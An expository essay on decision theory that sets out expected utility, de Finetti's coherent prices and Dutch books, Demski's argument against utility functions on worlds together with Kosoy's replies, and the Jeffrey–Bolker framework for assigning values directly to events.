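# Approximately Coherent Expectations as an Alternative to Utility Functions

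## Utility functions, expected values and coherence

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. It describes an agent, meaning a person or anything else that can deliberate and act, using probabilities and a utility function. The probabilities represent how likely the agent thinks various things are, and the utility function assigns each possible outcome a number for how good it is. Together they determine an expected value for every option, and according to the theory the agent should choose the option with the highest expected value.

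An alternative to utility functions keeps expected values but does not require them to come from a function that scores the whole world. On this view, an agent needs estimates of how good things will be if a given event happens, and those estimates must fit together well enough that nobody can easily exploit the agent.

### Worlds, events and expectations

In this literature, a world is a complete description of one way everything could be. It specifies whether it rains tomorrow and where every grain of sand lies. An event is anything that can be true or false and that an agent can have beliefs about, such as "it rains tomorrow" (philosophers also say "proposition"). The standard theory defines an event as a set of worlds, so the event "it rains tomorrow" is the set of all worlds in which it rains tomorrow. A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures the agent's confidence in an event.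 Probabilities obey three rules. They are never negative, an event that is certain to happen has probability 1, and when two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other does is the sum of their probabilities.

A random variable is a quantity whose value depends on which world is actual. Tomorrow's rainfall in millimetres and the payout of a raffle ticket are both random variables. In the standard theory, the expectation of a random variable is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. A utility function is also a random variable, because it assigns each world a number for how good that world is. Expected utility is the expectation of the utility function.

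In practice, nobody lists whole worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. It groups together all the worlds that differ only in ways the walker does not care about, which leaves a table with four cells.

| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
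| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 | 4 |

Leaving the umbrella has expected utility 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and taking it gives 5 for sure, so the walker should take it. If the utilities were instead 8 for dry and free, 4 for encumbered and 2 for wet, the outcomes would be in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would have expected utility 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 and taking it would give 4, so the walker should leave it. A ranking of outcomes is therefore not enough to determine the choice, because the distances between them also matter. The zero point and the unit don't matter, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, never changes which act has the higher expected utility, much as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit never changes which of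 two days was warmer.

The 4 in the table is the value of an event, "the walker leaves the umbrella at home", which is true in a vast number of worlds. The expected value of an event E is called its desirability, written V(E), and means how good the agent expects things to be if E is true. Standard theory derives V(E) by averaging the utilities of the worlds in which E is true. The dispute is about whether V(E) has to be derived from those utilities.

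### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

People can't find exact utilities by introspection, so expected utility theory needs to explain where the numbers come from. In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern took up the philosopher Frank Ramsey's 1926 idea of deriving utilities from an agent's preferences among lotteries. A lottery is a set of prizes, each with a stated chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with someone who likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. This person is offered a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is raised until the lottery seems exactly as good to them as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. That makes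 it 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, or 4 if they are 1 and 5.

This procedure assumes that people value lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern instead derived this from four conditions on preference.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
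- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, then some lottery with A and C as its prizes is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing A and B, each in the same proportion, with any third lottery leaves their order as it was.

Continuity rules out any outcome so terrible that the agent would refuse even the smallest chance of it in exchange for a modest gain. Many people feel that death is such an outcome, but they still accept a small risk of it when they cross a busy street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence means that the agent can ignore whatever two options have in common when choosing between them. It is the axiom that people most famously break, in a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953.

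The theorem concerns an agent's preferences over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes. These preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on the outcomes such that the agent always ranks lotteries by expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, restates the result for AI agents, where an outcome can be a complete history of the agent and its surroundings. He concludes that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms behaves *as if* it were maximizing the expectation of a utility function. The theorem does not require the agent to compute or store this function.

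A representation theorem shows that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximizing an expected value. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* counts four as the most influential, those of Ramsey, von Neumann and Morgenstern, Leonard Savage, and Richard Jeffrey. They differ in their axioms and in what they take preferences to be about. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns preferences among lotteries whose probabilities are given, like bets on a roulette wheel. A mountaineer wondering whether the weather will hold isn't given a probability. Savage's 1954 theorem applies to cases like hers because it derives both a probability function and a utility function from preferences among acts whose results depend on the state of the world.

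One popular argument for the axioms, at least for transitivity, is the money pump, a sequence of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own standards. Suppose an agent holds A, finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, yet strictly prefers A to C. It will swap A for B, then B for C, and then give up C and a dollar to get A back. It then has A again but one dollar less, and the cycle can repeat. Whether such arguments constrain real agents is much disputed.

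### De Finetti's fair prices

So far, probabilities have come first, and expectations have been averages computed from them. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of the subjective school of probability, reversed this order. Berkovitz explains in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* that de Finetti treated expectation as a primitive notion that need not be defined as a weighted sum, and held that probabilities are "coherent degrees of expectation". He called an expectation a "prevision".

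*Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (Pedersen and Alexander, 2025) describes an agent's prevision for an uncertain payoff as the price at which the agent judges it fair to exchange any number of units of that payoff. Suppose a contract pays one euro for every millimetre of rain on Saturday. An agent whose prevision for the contract is 2 regards two euros as the fair price, whether buying or selling. The agent need not have stated, or even considered, the probability of any particular amount of rain. Probability is the special case in which the payoff is a ticket worth 1 if an event happens and 0 if it does not, since the fair price of the ticket is then the agent's probability for the event.

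This demands a lot of an agent, which must name a single price for everything. De Finetti knew that nobody would take every bet the scheme calls for. In *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011) interpret the betting as a way to make the concept of probability precise in ideal circumstances. They quote de Finetti's comparison with physics, which also replaces the vague quantities of experience with exact ones. De Finetti resisted relaxing the scheme to let an agent set a higher price for selling than for buying and decline to trade at prices in between.

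In 1962 de Finetti and Savage argued with an example against giving an event a range of probabilities instead of a single one. A seller offers 100 tickets on an event A, priced at 1, 2 and so on up to 100 euros, each of which pays 100 euros if A happens. The seller also offers 100 tickets at the same prices that each pay 100 euros if A does not happen. An agent with a single probability of 0.63 buys the 63 cheapest tickets on A and the 37 cheapest against it. An agent whose probability is only "somewhere from 0.53 to 0.73" buys 53 and 27. The twenty tickets that the second agent passes up cost 910 euros in total and pay 1,000 whether or not A happens, so the second agent ends up 90 euros poorer than the first.

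Vicig and Seidenfeld reject the example's assumption that the second agent would judge each ticket in isolation and never consider the package. That seems right, since an agent with a range of probabilities could notice the sure profit as easily as anyone. But de Finetti's starting requirement of a fair price for every payoff already makes any two payoffs comparable, so his reversal keeps everything the completeness axiom requires.

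### Prices that guarantee a loss

De Finetti required an agent's prices to be coherent, meaning that no set of bets at those prices guarantees the agent a loss. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss even though the agent finds each bet acceptable.

Suppose an agent's fair price is 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains tomorrow, and 0.5 for a ticket that pays 1 if it does not. If a bookmaker sells it both tickets, the agent pays 1.10 and collects 1 whether or not it rains, so it always loses 0.10. The agent can avoid a guaranteed loss only if its two prices add up to exactly 1, because if they added up to less, the bookmaker could profit by buying both tickets from the agent instead.

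The second case involves no probabilities. Let X be a contract that pays one euro for each millimetre of rain on Saturday, Y the same contract for Sunday, and X+Y the contract for the whole weekend. An agent names fair prices of 2 euros for X, 3 for Y and 6 for X+Y. The bookmaker sells the agent the weekend contract for 6 and buys the two daily contracts from it for 2 and 3. The agent has paid 6 euros and received 5, and it must pay out on the daily contracts exactly what it receives on the weekend contract, so it loses 1 euro however much it rains. The loss arises entirely because the agent's expectation for X+Y differs from the sum of its expectations for X and Y.

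These are instances of a general result, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states in terms of betting quotients. A betting quotient is the price of a bet divided by the amount it pays if won. The Dutch-book theorem is that if an agent's betting quotients break any of the three rules of probability, there is a set of bets at those quotients that guarantees the agent a net loss. The proof covers each rule in turn. An agent with a negative price for a ticket will pay someone to take it, and may then owe the winnings as well. If an event is certain to happen, an agent who prices a ticket on it above 1 will overpay for a guaranteed payment of 1, and an agent who prices it below 1 will sell that payment for too little. If the prices of the parts don't add up to the price of the whole, the bookmaker buys the cheaper side from the agent and sells the agent the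 other, as in the rain example.

In 1955, R. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny independently proved the converse theorem, that an agent whose quotients obey the rules faces no such set of bets. Without it, the first theorem would be poor advice, because obeying the rules might not protect the agent. The converse holds because each fair bet has an expected gain of zero by the agent's own probabilities, so any finite collection of them does too, whereas a collection that lost money in every possible case would have a negative expected gain. Pedersen and Alexander give the matching result for previsions. For payoffs that have upper and lower limits, and that the agent can freely combine and rescale, prices are coherent exactly when they behave as an expectation should: a sure 1 costs 1, the price of a combination is the same combination of the prices, and a payoff that beats another by some fixed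 margin in every case costs more. Financial economists call this condition the absence of arbitrage, and *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti’s early contributions* (2023) presents de Finetti as a precursor of the modern theory of asset prices.

The second rule depends on what counts as "certain". Suppose a long mathematical statement is provable but nobody has found the proof, and an agent prices a ticket on it at 0.5. If logical truths count as certain, the agent has broken the second rule and can be made to take a sure loss, yet 0.5 may be the most sensible price available to it. No algorithm can determine, for every sentence, whether it is a logical truth. A reasoner with limited computing power therefore can't be expected to be perfectly coherent, and a theory for such reasoners can require only approximate coherence, which allows errors that are small, that shrink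 over time, or that no bettor with limited computing power can exploit without bound.

De Finetti's prices do not eliminate utility. His payoffs depend on the state of the world, and Pedersen and Alexander assume at the outset that they come in units of utility. But an agent could treat goodness the way de Finetti treated rainfall, and have expectations of how well things will go given this event or that, without first saying how good each world is. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey laid the groundwork for arguing that an agent whose expectations of this kind are coherent need not have a utility function. His book *The Logic of Decision* (1965) assigns probabilities and desirabilities to events directly. The AI-safety researcher Abram Demski later argued explicitly that such an agent need not have one. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) combines Jeffrey's approach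 with logical induction, a method of pricing mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and requires only that an agent's expectations not be too easy to exploit.

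## The case against a utility function on worlds

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* has a narrower target than its title suggests. Demski rejects only one account of where expected values come from, which he calls reductive utility. It has three tenets:

- The worlds that an agent has beliefs about are, more or less, the possible physical configurations of the universe.
- A utility function that gives each of these worlds a number represents the agent's preferences.
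- A computer program can calculate that number from a description of the world.

Demski had heard people defend this view in conversation but never seen a written defence, and he admits he may be attacking a straw man. Still, people can easily accept each tenet without noticing.

### Why the view is tempting

Physics suggests that the universe consists of some basic stuff, such as quarks or vibrating strings, and that the facts about this stuff settle everything else. For example, the positions of all the particles settle whether a room contains a chair. If these are the only facts, it seems natural to say that beliefs are ultimately about them. The philosopher Thomas Nagel called this standpoint the "view from nowhere". Demski allows a few exceptions, such as an agent's beliefs about where in the universe it is.

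Defining utility on worlds lets an agent care about things it never observes. Some theories of AI define utility on the agent's stream of perceptions instead. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) does so, and concedes that this is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of family and friends rather than the family and friends themselves. A utility function on worlds avoids that problem, but if the agent values beauty, the function must include a way to detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks. It also leaves no room for uncertainty about value once the agent knows all the physical facts. An agent that knows the position of every particle can't still wonder whether the suffering of insects matters, unless the answer somehow follows from the positions.

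Requiring a utility function to be a program looks harmless, because an agent can hardly use a function it can't evaluate, and if the function is in a human brain, the brain must be able to run it. Demski wrote the essay partly because another alignment researcher had said something similar around 2019. One reader objected that people routinely pursue goals they can't evaluate. A general can't calculate the chance of winning the war from everything he knows, but he can often tell which of two moves makes victory more likely. Demski replied that the assumption is still reasonable on its face. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, also relies on rough valuations of unfinished positions, but it learns them from feedback, and the feedback requires something that can score a finished game.

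### Values and the progress of physics

An ontology is the set of things and properties an agent uses to describe the world. Human beings valued people, friendship and beauty long before anyone had heard of quarks, and they still don't have a final physics. If an agent's utility function takes arrangements of particles as its input, and the agent then learns that there are only fields, the function no longer has a valid input. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes this as a crisis, because the agent's original goal may not be well-defined in its new ontology. The agent has to resolve the crisis before it can plan.

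When physicists discovered quarks, people didn't have to reconsider whether to love their children. Demski takes this to suggest that a theory of preference should start with the agent and whatever the agent can think about. In his view, tables and quarks have equal standing because the agent infers both from experience, and it can have beliefs and values about either.

He also doubts that an agent has any use for worlds, even if "world" means a situation as the agent imagines it. Someone can imagine that it rains tomorrow, then that the neighbour has a red umbrella, then that the umbrella was a present, and there is always another detail to add. A world would be an event so specific that it settles every question. Nothing guarantees that such events exist, and if they don't, a utility function on worlds has no inputs. The axioms that Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out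 for assigning values directly to events assume that no event is that specific.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, agrees that the ontology problem is real but proposes a simpler solution. Utility can be a function of the world as described in whatever ontology the values belong to, which she calls the macroscopic ontology. A person who cares about people has some model of what a person is, with many adjustable parameters and perhaps a fuzzy boundary, and their utility function applies to descriptions in those terms. Physics adds a more detailed account of how the things in the macroscopic description behave, so learning about quarks improves the agent's predictions without changing its utility function.

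Demski doubted that human values belong to any one ontology. If people value beautiful things whether or not anyone ever sees them, it is unclear what sort of object the beauty belongs to. People also move between ontologies. Someone might think about the world partly as a classical economist and partly as a hippie, and since these outlooks largely concern different entities, averaging them won't combine their values. Combining them takes philosophical work, and Demski saw no reason to assume that it ever ends in a function of some fixed set of entities. Kosoy found the beauty example ill-defined and asked for a plainer one, such as an agent that wants diamonds. She explained the economist and the hippie by saying that humans are only partly coherent and that their preferences change over time. In her view, an AI would have to learn how they change, but a theory of ideal agents needn't derive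 those changes from principles of rationality.

Kosoy's proposal looks sufficient for an agent that wants diamonds. But it requires a fixed ontology, and nobody has written one down for people, though that doesn't prove there isn't one.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

The macroscopic proposal still needs a link between the agent's values and its physics. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Alexander Appel argue that the obvious link, a translation from each physical theory into the vocabulary of the values, invites absurd hypotheses. Once an agent has a translation that picks out paperclips, adding that a constant of nature will double if all the paperclips turn red makes a hypothesis only slightly more complex. So an agent that favours simple hypotheses will take this one too seriously.

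Their alternative builds on infra-Bayesianism. In the podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (AXRP, 2022), Kosoy describes it as a theory for cases where the agent can't assume that its hypotheses include the true environment. An agent that is a small part of the universe is always in this position. An infra-Bayesian agent holds a set of probability distributions instead of one, and chooses the action with the best worst-case expected result across the set. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, each hypothesis covers both the physical state of the universe and the outputs of computer programs. An operation called the bridge transform determines which computations the universe runs. Roughly, the universe runs a computation if the physical facts are compatible with only one answer to it. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) gives the example of 7 × 9: if somebody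 has worked it out on a calculator, the history of the universe is compatible only with the answer 63. Utility is assigned to computations, not physical states. An agent that wants diamonds picks a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a meaning, and a history full of diamonds counts as real if the universe runs the computation that simulates it. The utility function can therefore stay the same if physicists replace particles with strings.

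The original version of infra-Bayesian physicalism had an odd consequence, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. Roughly, the more computations the universe runs, the better. The destruction of everything is then always the worst possible outcome, although people can easily imagine worlds they would consider worse than nothing. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* replaces the bridge transform with one that doesn't impose the principle. The theory still lacks an account of how such an agent learns.

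So the ontology problem alone doesn't refute utility functions, because a utility function can survive a change of physics. But in Kosoy and Appel's theory it survives because its domain is no longer the set of physical configurations. Kosoy and Demski both give up that part of reductive utility, but they disagree about what should replace it. In her review of Demski's essay, Kosoy says that valuing events directly is at best a hint of a solution. She says a complete theory would specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how their desirabilities change with observation, and would include a proof of something useful about the result. Her complaint is fair, because giving chairs and quarks equal standing doesn't explain how a discovery about quarks should affect an agent's beliefs about chairs.

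### A button that no program can score

Demski's argument about computation rests on an example adapted from a puzzle called the procrastination paradox. An agent can press a button on any day, and there is no last day. The world is worth +10 if the agent ever presses the button and −10 if it never does. There is no penalty for waiting another day. Each history is an endless string of digits, one per day, with 1 for a press and 0 for an idle day. Every string that contains a 1, such as 0001000…, is worth +10, and only the string of all zeros is worth −10.

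A program computes a utility function if, for any history and any margin of error, it eventually stops and prints a number within that margin of the true utility. Suppose a program could do this for the button with a margin of 1. On the all-zero history, where the true utility is −10, it must stop and print a number between −11 and −9. By then it has read only finitely many digits, say the first thousand. On a history in which the agent first presses the button on day 1,001, the program reads the same thousand zeros, stops at the same point and prints the same number, but the true utility is +10. The same argument rules out any program for any margin below 10. With a margin of 10 the task is trivial, because the program can always print 0.

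*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* defines computability in an equivalent way. A program reads the first days of a history and computes a lower and an upper bound on the utility, and the two bounds must converge to the same number as it reads further. In the button example, the bounds stay at −10 and +10 for as long as the agent is idle, so they never converge if it stays idle forever.

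The general requirement behind this is continuity, which means that histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) gives a strong version of the result. If each day has finitely many possibilities, then for any computable score on infinite histories and any margin of error, a program can find a number of days H such that all histories with the same first H days have scores within that margin of one another. If no single H worked for every history, there would be longer and longer openings on which the scoring program had not yet stopped. Some of these would join up into an infinite history on which it never stops, so the score would not be computable.

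Many familiar objectives are continuous. Suppose an agent can earn up to 1 point on the first day, up to half a point on the second, a quarter on the third and so on. Everything after the eleventh day adds up to less than a thousandth of a point, so the first eleven days determine the total to within that margin. The button is different because a press counts in full no matter how late it comes.

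Some readers of the essay discussed a weaker standard, under which a program must eventually settle on the right answer but doesn't have to indicate when it has settled. For example, a program could print −10 each day until the button is pressed and +10 every day after that, which settles on the right answer on every history. Someone who accepts this standard can keep a utility function on worlds and still care about the button.

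### Updating the expected value

An agent with expectations about events needs a probability that it will ever press the button and a way to change that probability as the days pass, but it doesn't need to score a whole history.

Demski gives it the following beliefs. The probability that it first presses the button on day t is 2^−(t+1), which is 1/4 for day 1, 1/8 for day 2, 1/16 for day 3 and so on. These add up to 1/2, and the other 1/2 is the probability that it never presses. After n idle days, the probabilities for the days still to come add up to 2^−(n+1), while "never" still has its original 1/2. The chance of an eventual press is therefore

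2^−(n+1) / (2^−(n+1) + 1/2) = 1/(1 + 2^n).

If p is this chance, the expected value is 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10.

| Idle days so far | Chance of an eventual press | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |

These numbers are consistent with each other. Before day 1, the agent expects to press that day with probability 1/4, which would raise its expected value to +10, and to stay idle with probability 3/4, which would lower it to −3.3. The average is 2.5 − 2.5 = 0, which is its expected value at the start. The same check works on every later day. The numbers in the table are expectations of a utility function that no program can compute, but a short calculation gives each of them.

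The example treats the press as something the agent predicts, like the weather. If the agent can also choose, it will press at once, because pressing is certain to be worth +10 and waiting is worth less if there is any doubt about a later press. Demski doesn't claim to have solved the procrastination paradox, which concerns what an agent can know about its own future decisions. When delay brings some benefit, even an agent with coherent expectations might put off the press forever. The same danger arises with logical induction.

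### What continuity buys

Kosoy finds discontinuous utility functions strange and poorly motivated. One of her reasons is that an agent with such a function may have no best policy. The plain button has a best policy, which is to press today (or on any other fixed day), but a small change to the example removes it. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an agent that earns 1 − 1/t if it first takes a certain action at step t, and nothing if it never does. Acting at step 2 earns 0.5, and acting at step 10 earns 0.9. Whatever step the agent chooses, it would earn more by acting one step later, so it has no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, from maximizing rewards to maximizing any continuous utility function, and they need continuity to guarantee that a best policy exists.

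Continuity also helps with learning. Yang and colleagues prove that if a program can compute the score of a history, then a learning algorithm can find a policy that is very probably close to the best one, using limited experience and computation. The proof cuts off every history after H days, which makes the problem finite. They had shown earlier that no such guarantee holds in general for goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language that can express "the agent eventually presses the button". Continuity is sufficient but not necessary for learning, though they suspect that most of the learnable objectives in the literature have it.

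Demski replied that an agent without a best policy could instead aim for a limit on its losses, much as logical induction limits the mistakes in a reasoner's beliefs. He conceded that this is harder to do for utility than for beliefs. He mainly wants a theory that covers every preference a rational agent could have, so that it doesn't rule out some human preferences by accident. He suspects that such a theory will eventually help with guarantees about learning, though he hasn't tested this. Kosoy distrusts generality for its own sake. She points out that researchers don't yet thoroughly understand agents with computable utility functions, so they can't yet say which generalizations they need.

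Some fairly ordinary preferences have this shape. Someone who wants humanity never to die out has one, since no finite stretch of history can confirm that it never will. A continuous function would represent their preferences if they would settle for humanity surviving a very long time, or if they care less about the distant future. But a theory of rationality shouldn't assume either just because continuous functions are easier to work with. The results about learning and best policies show that these preferences are hard to satisfy, but they don't settle whether anyone has them.

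### A random program at the button

Kosoy's sharpest objection is about the beliefs in the button example, where Demski chose probabilities that are easy to add up. In the review, Kosoy asks how often an agent with an uncomputable utility function will have expectations that it can compute, and gives a case in which it can't compute them.

Suppose someone picks a computer program at random by tossing a fair coin for each binary digit of its code. A machine starts the program and presses the button on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. The probability of a press on any given day can in principle be computed by trying every possibility, because a program can read only a limited number of coin tosses in n steps. But the probability that the machine *ever* presses the button is the probability that a random program halts, which is called Chaitin's constant and usually written Ω.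 No program can compute Ω. The expected value of the button is 20Ω − 10, so no program can compute that either.

To see why, suppose someone knew the first hundred binary digits of Ω. They could run all programs side by side and, each time a program of length L halted, add its probability, 2^−L, to a running total. Eventually the total would reach the number formed by those hundred digits. Any program of a hundred digits or fewer that was still running would then never halt, because halting would add at least 2^−100 and push the total above Ω. With enough digits of Ω, one could therefore determine whether any given program halts, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this.

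The objection depends on countable additivity, which extends the addition of probabilities to infinite lists of events. Under this rule, the probability that the button is ever pressed must equal the sum of the probabilities that it is pressed on day 1, day 2 and so on. Replying to another reader, Demski called the rule the root of the computational difficulty. An agent can't enforce it by checking finitely many of its beliefs, and he thinks a theory based on events can do without it.

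Without countable additivity, an agent facing the random program can assign an eventual press any probability from Ω to 1, because that probability only has to be at least as high as the probability of a press by any particular day. The agent could, for instance, be certain that the machine will eventually press the button. This belief is computable, and no finite set of bets at the agent's prices would guarantee it a loss. It is also a bad belief, because many random programs never halt and no number of idle days would change the agent's mind. Dropping countable additivity therefore answers Kosoy's example only formally. A better answer would be an agent whose estimates improve as it runs more programs, which logical induction roughly provides, but such an agent is only approximately coherent and still can't know how close its estimate is.

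### The choice of worlds

Another reader thought the button example proved nothing because Demski had picked a bad set of worlds. If all that matters is whether the agent ever presses the button, two worlds are enough, "pressed" and "never pressed". The utility function is then a table with two entries, which any program can compute.

Demski answered that two worlds can't represent what the agent sees. Each day it observes only whether it presses the button that day, not whether it will ever press it. The reader replied that the worlds to which utility applies don't have to contain everything the agent has beliefs about. Savage's theory supports this reply. It assigns probabilities to states of the world and utilities to outcomes, so a problem can have infinitely many states and just two outcomes. The reader accepted that this moves the difficulty from the utility function to the probability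 of "pressed". Demski saw this as a step towards his own position, since the agent now assigns values to a couple of events rather than to complete worlds. The argument from computability does seem to work only against views that require complete worlds, such as reductive utility.

One could also keep complete worlds and describe them differently. Put an extra digit at the front of each history, 1 if the agent ever presses the button and 0 if it doesn't, and a program can compute the utility from that digit alone. But the string 1000… then describes no world, because its first digit indicates a press and the rest record none. Demski challenged his readers to find a way of describing worlds that makes the utility computable, covers every world and has no meaningless strings. This is impossible if a program must also be able to read from the description what happened on each day. Consider a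 program that first computes the utility, stops if it is −10, and otherwise searches for the day of the press. If every string described a world, the program would stop on every string, so by the argument about H it would never need to read more than some fixed number of digits. It could then give only finitely many different answers, but the agent can press the button on any of infinitely many days. A defender of computable utility on complete worlds therefore has to accept some strings that describe nothing, which is inelegant but not a fatal objection.

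The same reader pointed out that a real agent would run out of memory long before infinity became a problem. This objection is harder to answer, because if the button stops working after a thousand days, a program can check every day and compute the utility exactly. Demski agreed that realistic limits make both theories implausible as they stand, since both involve infinitely large objects. He still thought that a limited agent would find it easier to handle short statements about events than complete descriptions of worlds, but this is a claim about convenience rather than about what programs can compute.

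### Three claims in one

In the discussion below the essay, Demski conceded that he had set up a false dichotomy. He had wanted to make three separate points:

- An agent can have beliefs about events directly, without worlds, and this is more flexible and closer to how people reason.
- It can also assign values to events directly, with similar advantages.
- An uncomputable utility function seems bizarre if utility is a function of worlds, but much less so if the agent has coherent expectations about events and the function on worlds is only something that a theorist could construct to match them.

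He had built computability into the view he was attacking, which made all three look like a single choice. The essay argues that there may be a more useful alternative to one specific view that includes utility functions. He also admitted that it makes no real case against utility functions as such.

The objections to the button don't affect the claims about believing and valuing events, because those claims don't depend on the button. The claim about computability is more technical. Given a probability function and a utility function on worlds, one can calculate the expected value of every event with nonzero probability. Demski had heard that one can also derive a utility function on worlds from the values of events, but only through a proof that the function exists, which doesn't show how to calculate it. If so, the two approaches may describe the same agents in principle, while the approach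 based on events describes more of the agents whose probabilities and values a program can compute. Demski said he hadn't shown this in detail, and Kosoy's random program suggests that the additional agents may be rare.

In a separate discussion of whether utility theory is a good way to think about goals, Demski objected to utility functions because they require a particular type of input, such as worlds, but said that "expectation functions" can save utility theory. An expectation function takes any proposition, or a weighted combination of several, and returns the agent's expectation for it. The propositions can be about the agent's own goals, so someone who wants pizza can also expect that not wanting it would be better.

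## Assigning values directly to events: the Jeffrey–Bolker framework

In *The Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey treated beliefs and desires as attitudes to the same things, namely events. For example, an agent can be fairly confident that it will go swimming with friends tomorrow and also hope that it will. Ethan Bolker found conditions under which a ranking of events from best to worst is enough to give every event both a probability and a desirability.

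### Events that can always be more specific

The events form a Boolean algebra, so if A and B are events, then "not A", "A and B" and "A or B" are too. The algebra therefore contains an event T that is certain to happen, such as "I swim or I don't", and an impossible event, such as "I swim and I don't". The agent ranks every event except the impossible one.

Bolker's theorem also requires the algebra to be atomless, which means that every possible event has a more specific possible event inside it. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the example of a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer might or might not get cramp, a swimmer with cramp might or might not drown, and so on without end. Savage had used the same swim as an example of an outcome, something with a value of its own. Broome points out that the value of the swim depends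 on how likely cramp is, and so on the agent's beliefs. In an atomless algebra the value of every event depends on the agent's beliefs in this way, and no event is specific enough to be a world.

The algebra must also be complete, meaning that for any collection of events, even an infinite one, it contains a smallest event that covers them all. For example, if it contains "the parcel arrives on day 1", "the parcel arrives on day 2" and so on forever, it must also contain the narrowest event that each of these implies. This kind of completeness is unrelated to the completeness of preferences.

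### Four axioms

The first axiom, ordering, applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's completeness and transitivity to events. By transitivity, someone who prefers news of a friend's visit to news of a parcel's arrival, and news of the parcel to news of a power cut, must prefer news of the visit to news of the power cut.

The averaging axiom applies to any two events A and B that can't both be true. If the agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" ranks strictly between them. If the agent is indifferent between A and B, then "A or B" ranks equally with both. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of someone who prefers visiting the Museum of Jurassic Technology to visiting the Getty Museum. This person ranks visiting one or the other below a sure visit to the first and above a sure visit to the second.

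Impartiality is less obvious. It relies on a test that uses an agent's preferences to find out whether it considers two events equally probable. Suppose a dentist might see a patient on Monday or Tuesday, or cancel. The patient dislikes both days equally and would welcome a cancellation. If the patient thinks Monday is more likely than Tuesday, then "Monday or cancelled" is worse news than "Tuesday or cancelled", because it is more likely to mean an appointment. If the patient is indifferent between these two, they must consider Monday and Tuesday equally probable. Impartiality requires the test to have the same result whatever third event replaces the cancellation, as long as it rules out both days. So the patient must also be indifferent between "Monday or Christmas Eve" and "Tuesday or Christmas Eve".

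Take three mutually exclusive events A, B and C, and suppose the agent is indifferent between A and B but not between A and C. If it is also indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", the axiom requires it to be indifferent between "A or D" and "B or D" for every D that excludes A and B. Broome objects that the axiom's test works only because the value of "A or C" is a probability-weighted average, which is what the axioms are supposed to establish. He adds that one of Savage's axioms has the same flaw.

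Continuity concerns infinite sequences of events that get steadily broader or narrower. For example, "the parcel arrives within n days" gets broader as n grows. Suppose the smallest event that covers all of these is "the parcel arrives eventually", and the customer ranks it above a partial refund and below a full refund with an apology. Continuity then requires the customer to rank "the parcel arrives within n days" between the two refunds for all large enough n.

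### The averaging formula

Suppose an event A splits into two mutually exclusive parts, A1 and A2. Its desirability is then

V(A) = [P(A1)V(A1) + P(A2)V(A2)] / P(A).

Since P(A1)/P(A) is the probability of A1 given A, the formula makes V(A) the value the agent expects if A is true.

Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.38 to swimming without cramp, which has desirability 10, and 0.02 to swimming with cramp, which has desirability −50. Swimming then has probability 0.4 and desirability (0.38 × 10 − 0.02 × 50)/0.4 = 7. The −50 is calculated the same way. The agent assigns probability 0.001 to getting cramp and drowning, with desirability −1,000, and 0.019 to getting cramp and reaching the shore, with desirability 0, which gives (−0.001 × 1,000 + 0.019 × 0)/0.02 = −50. If the agent came to think drowning half as likely, the desirability of swimming with cramp would rise to −25 and that of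 swimming to 8.25, although its tastes had not changed.

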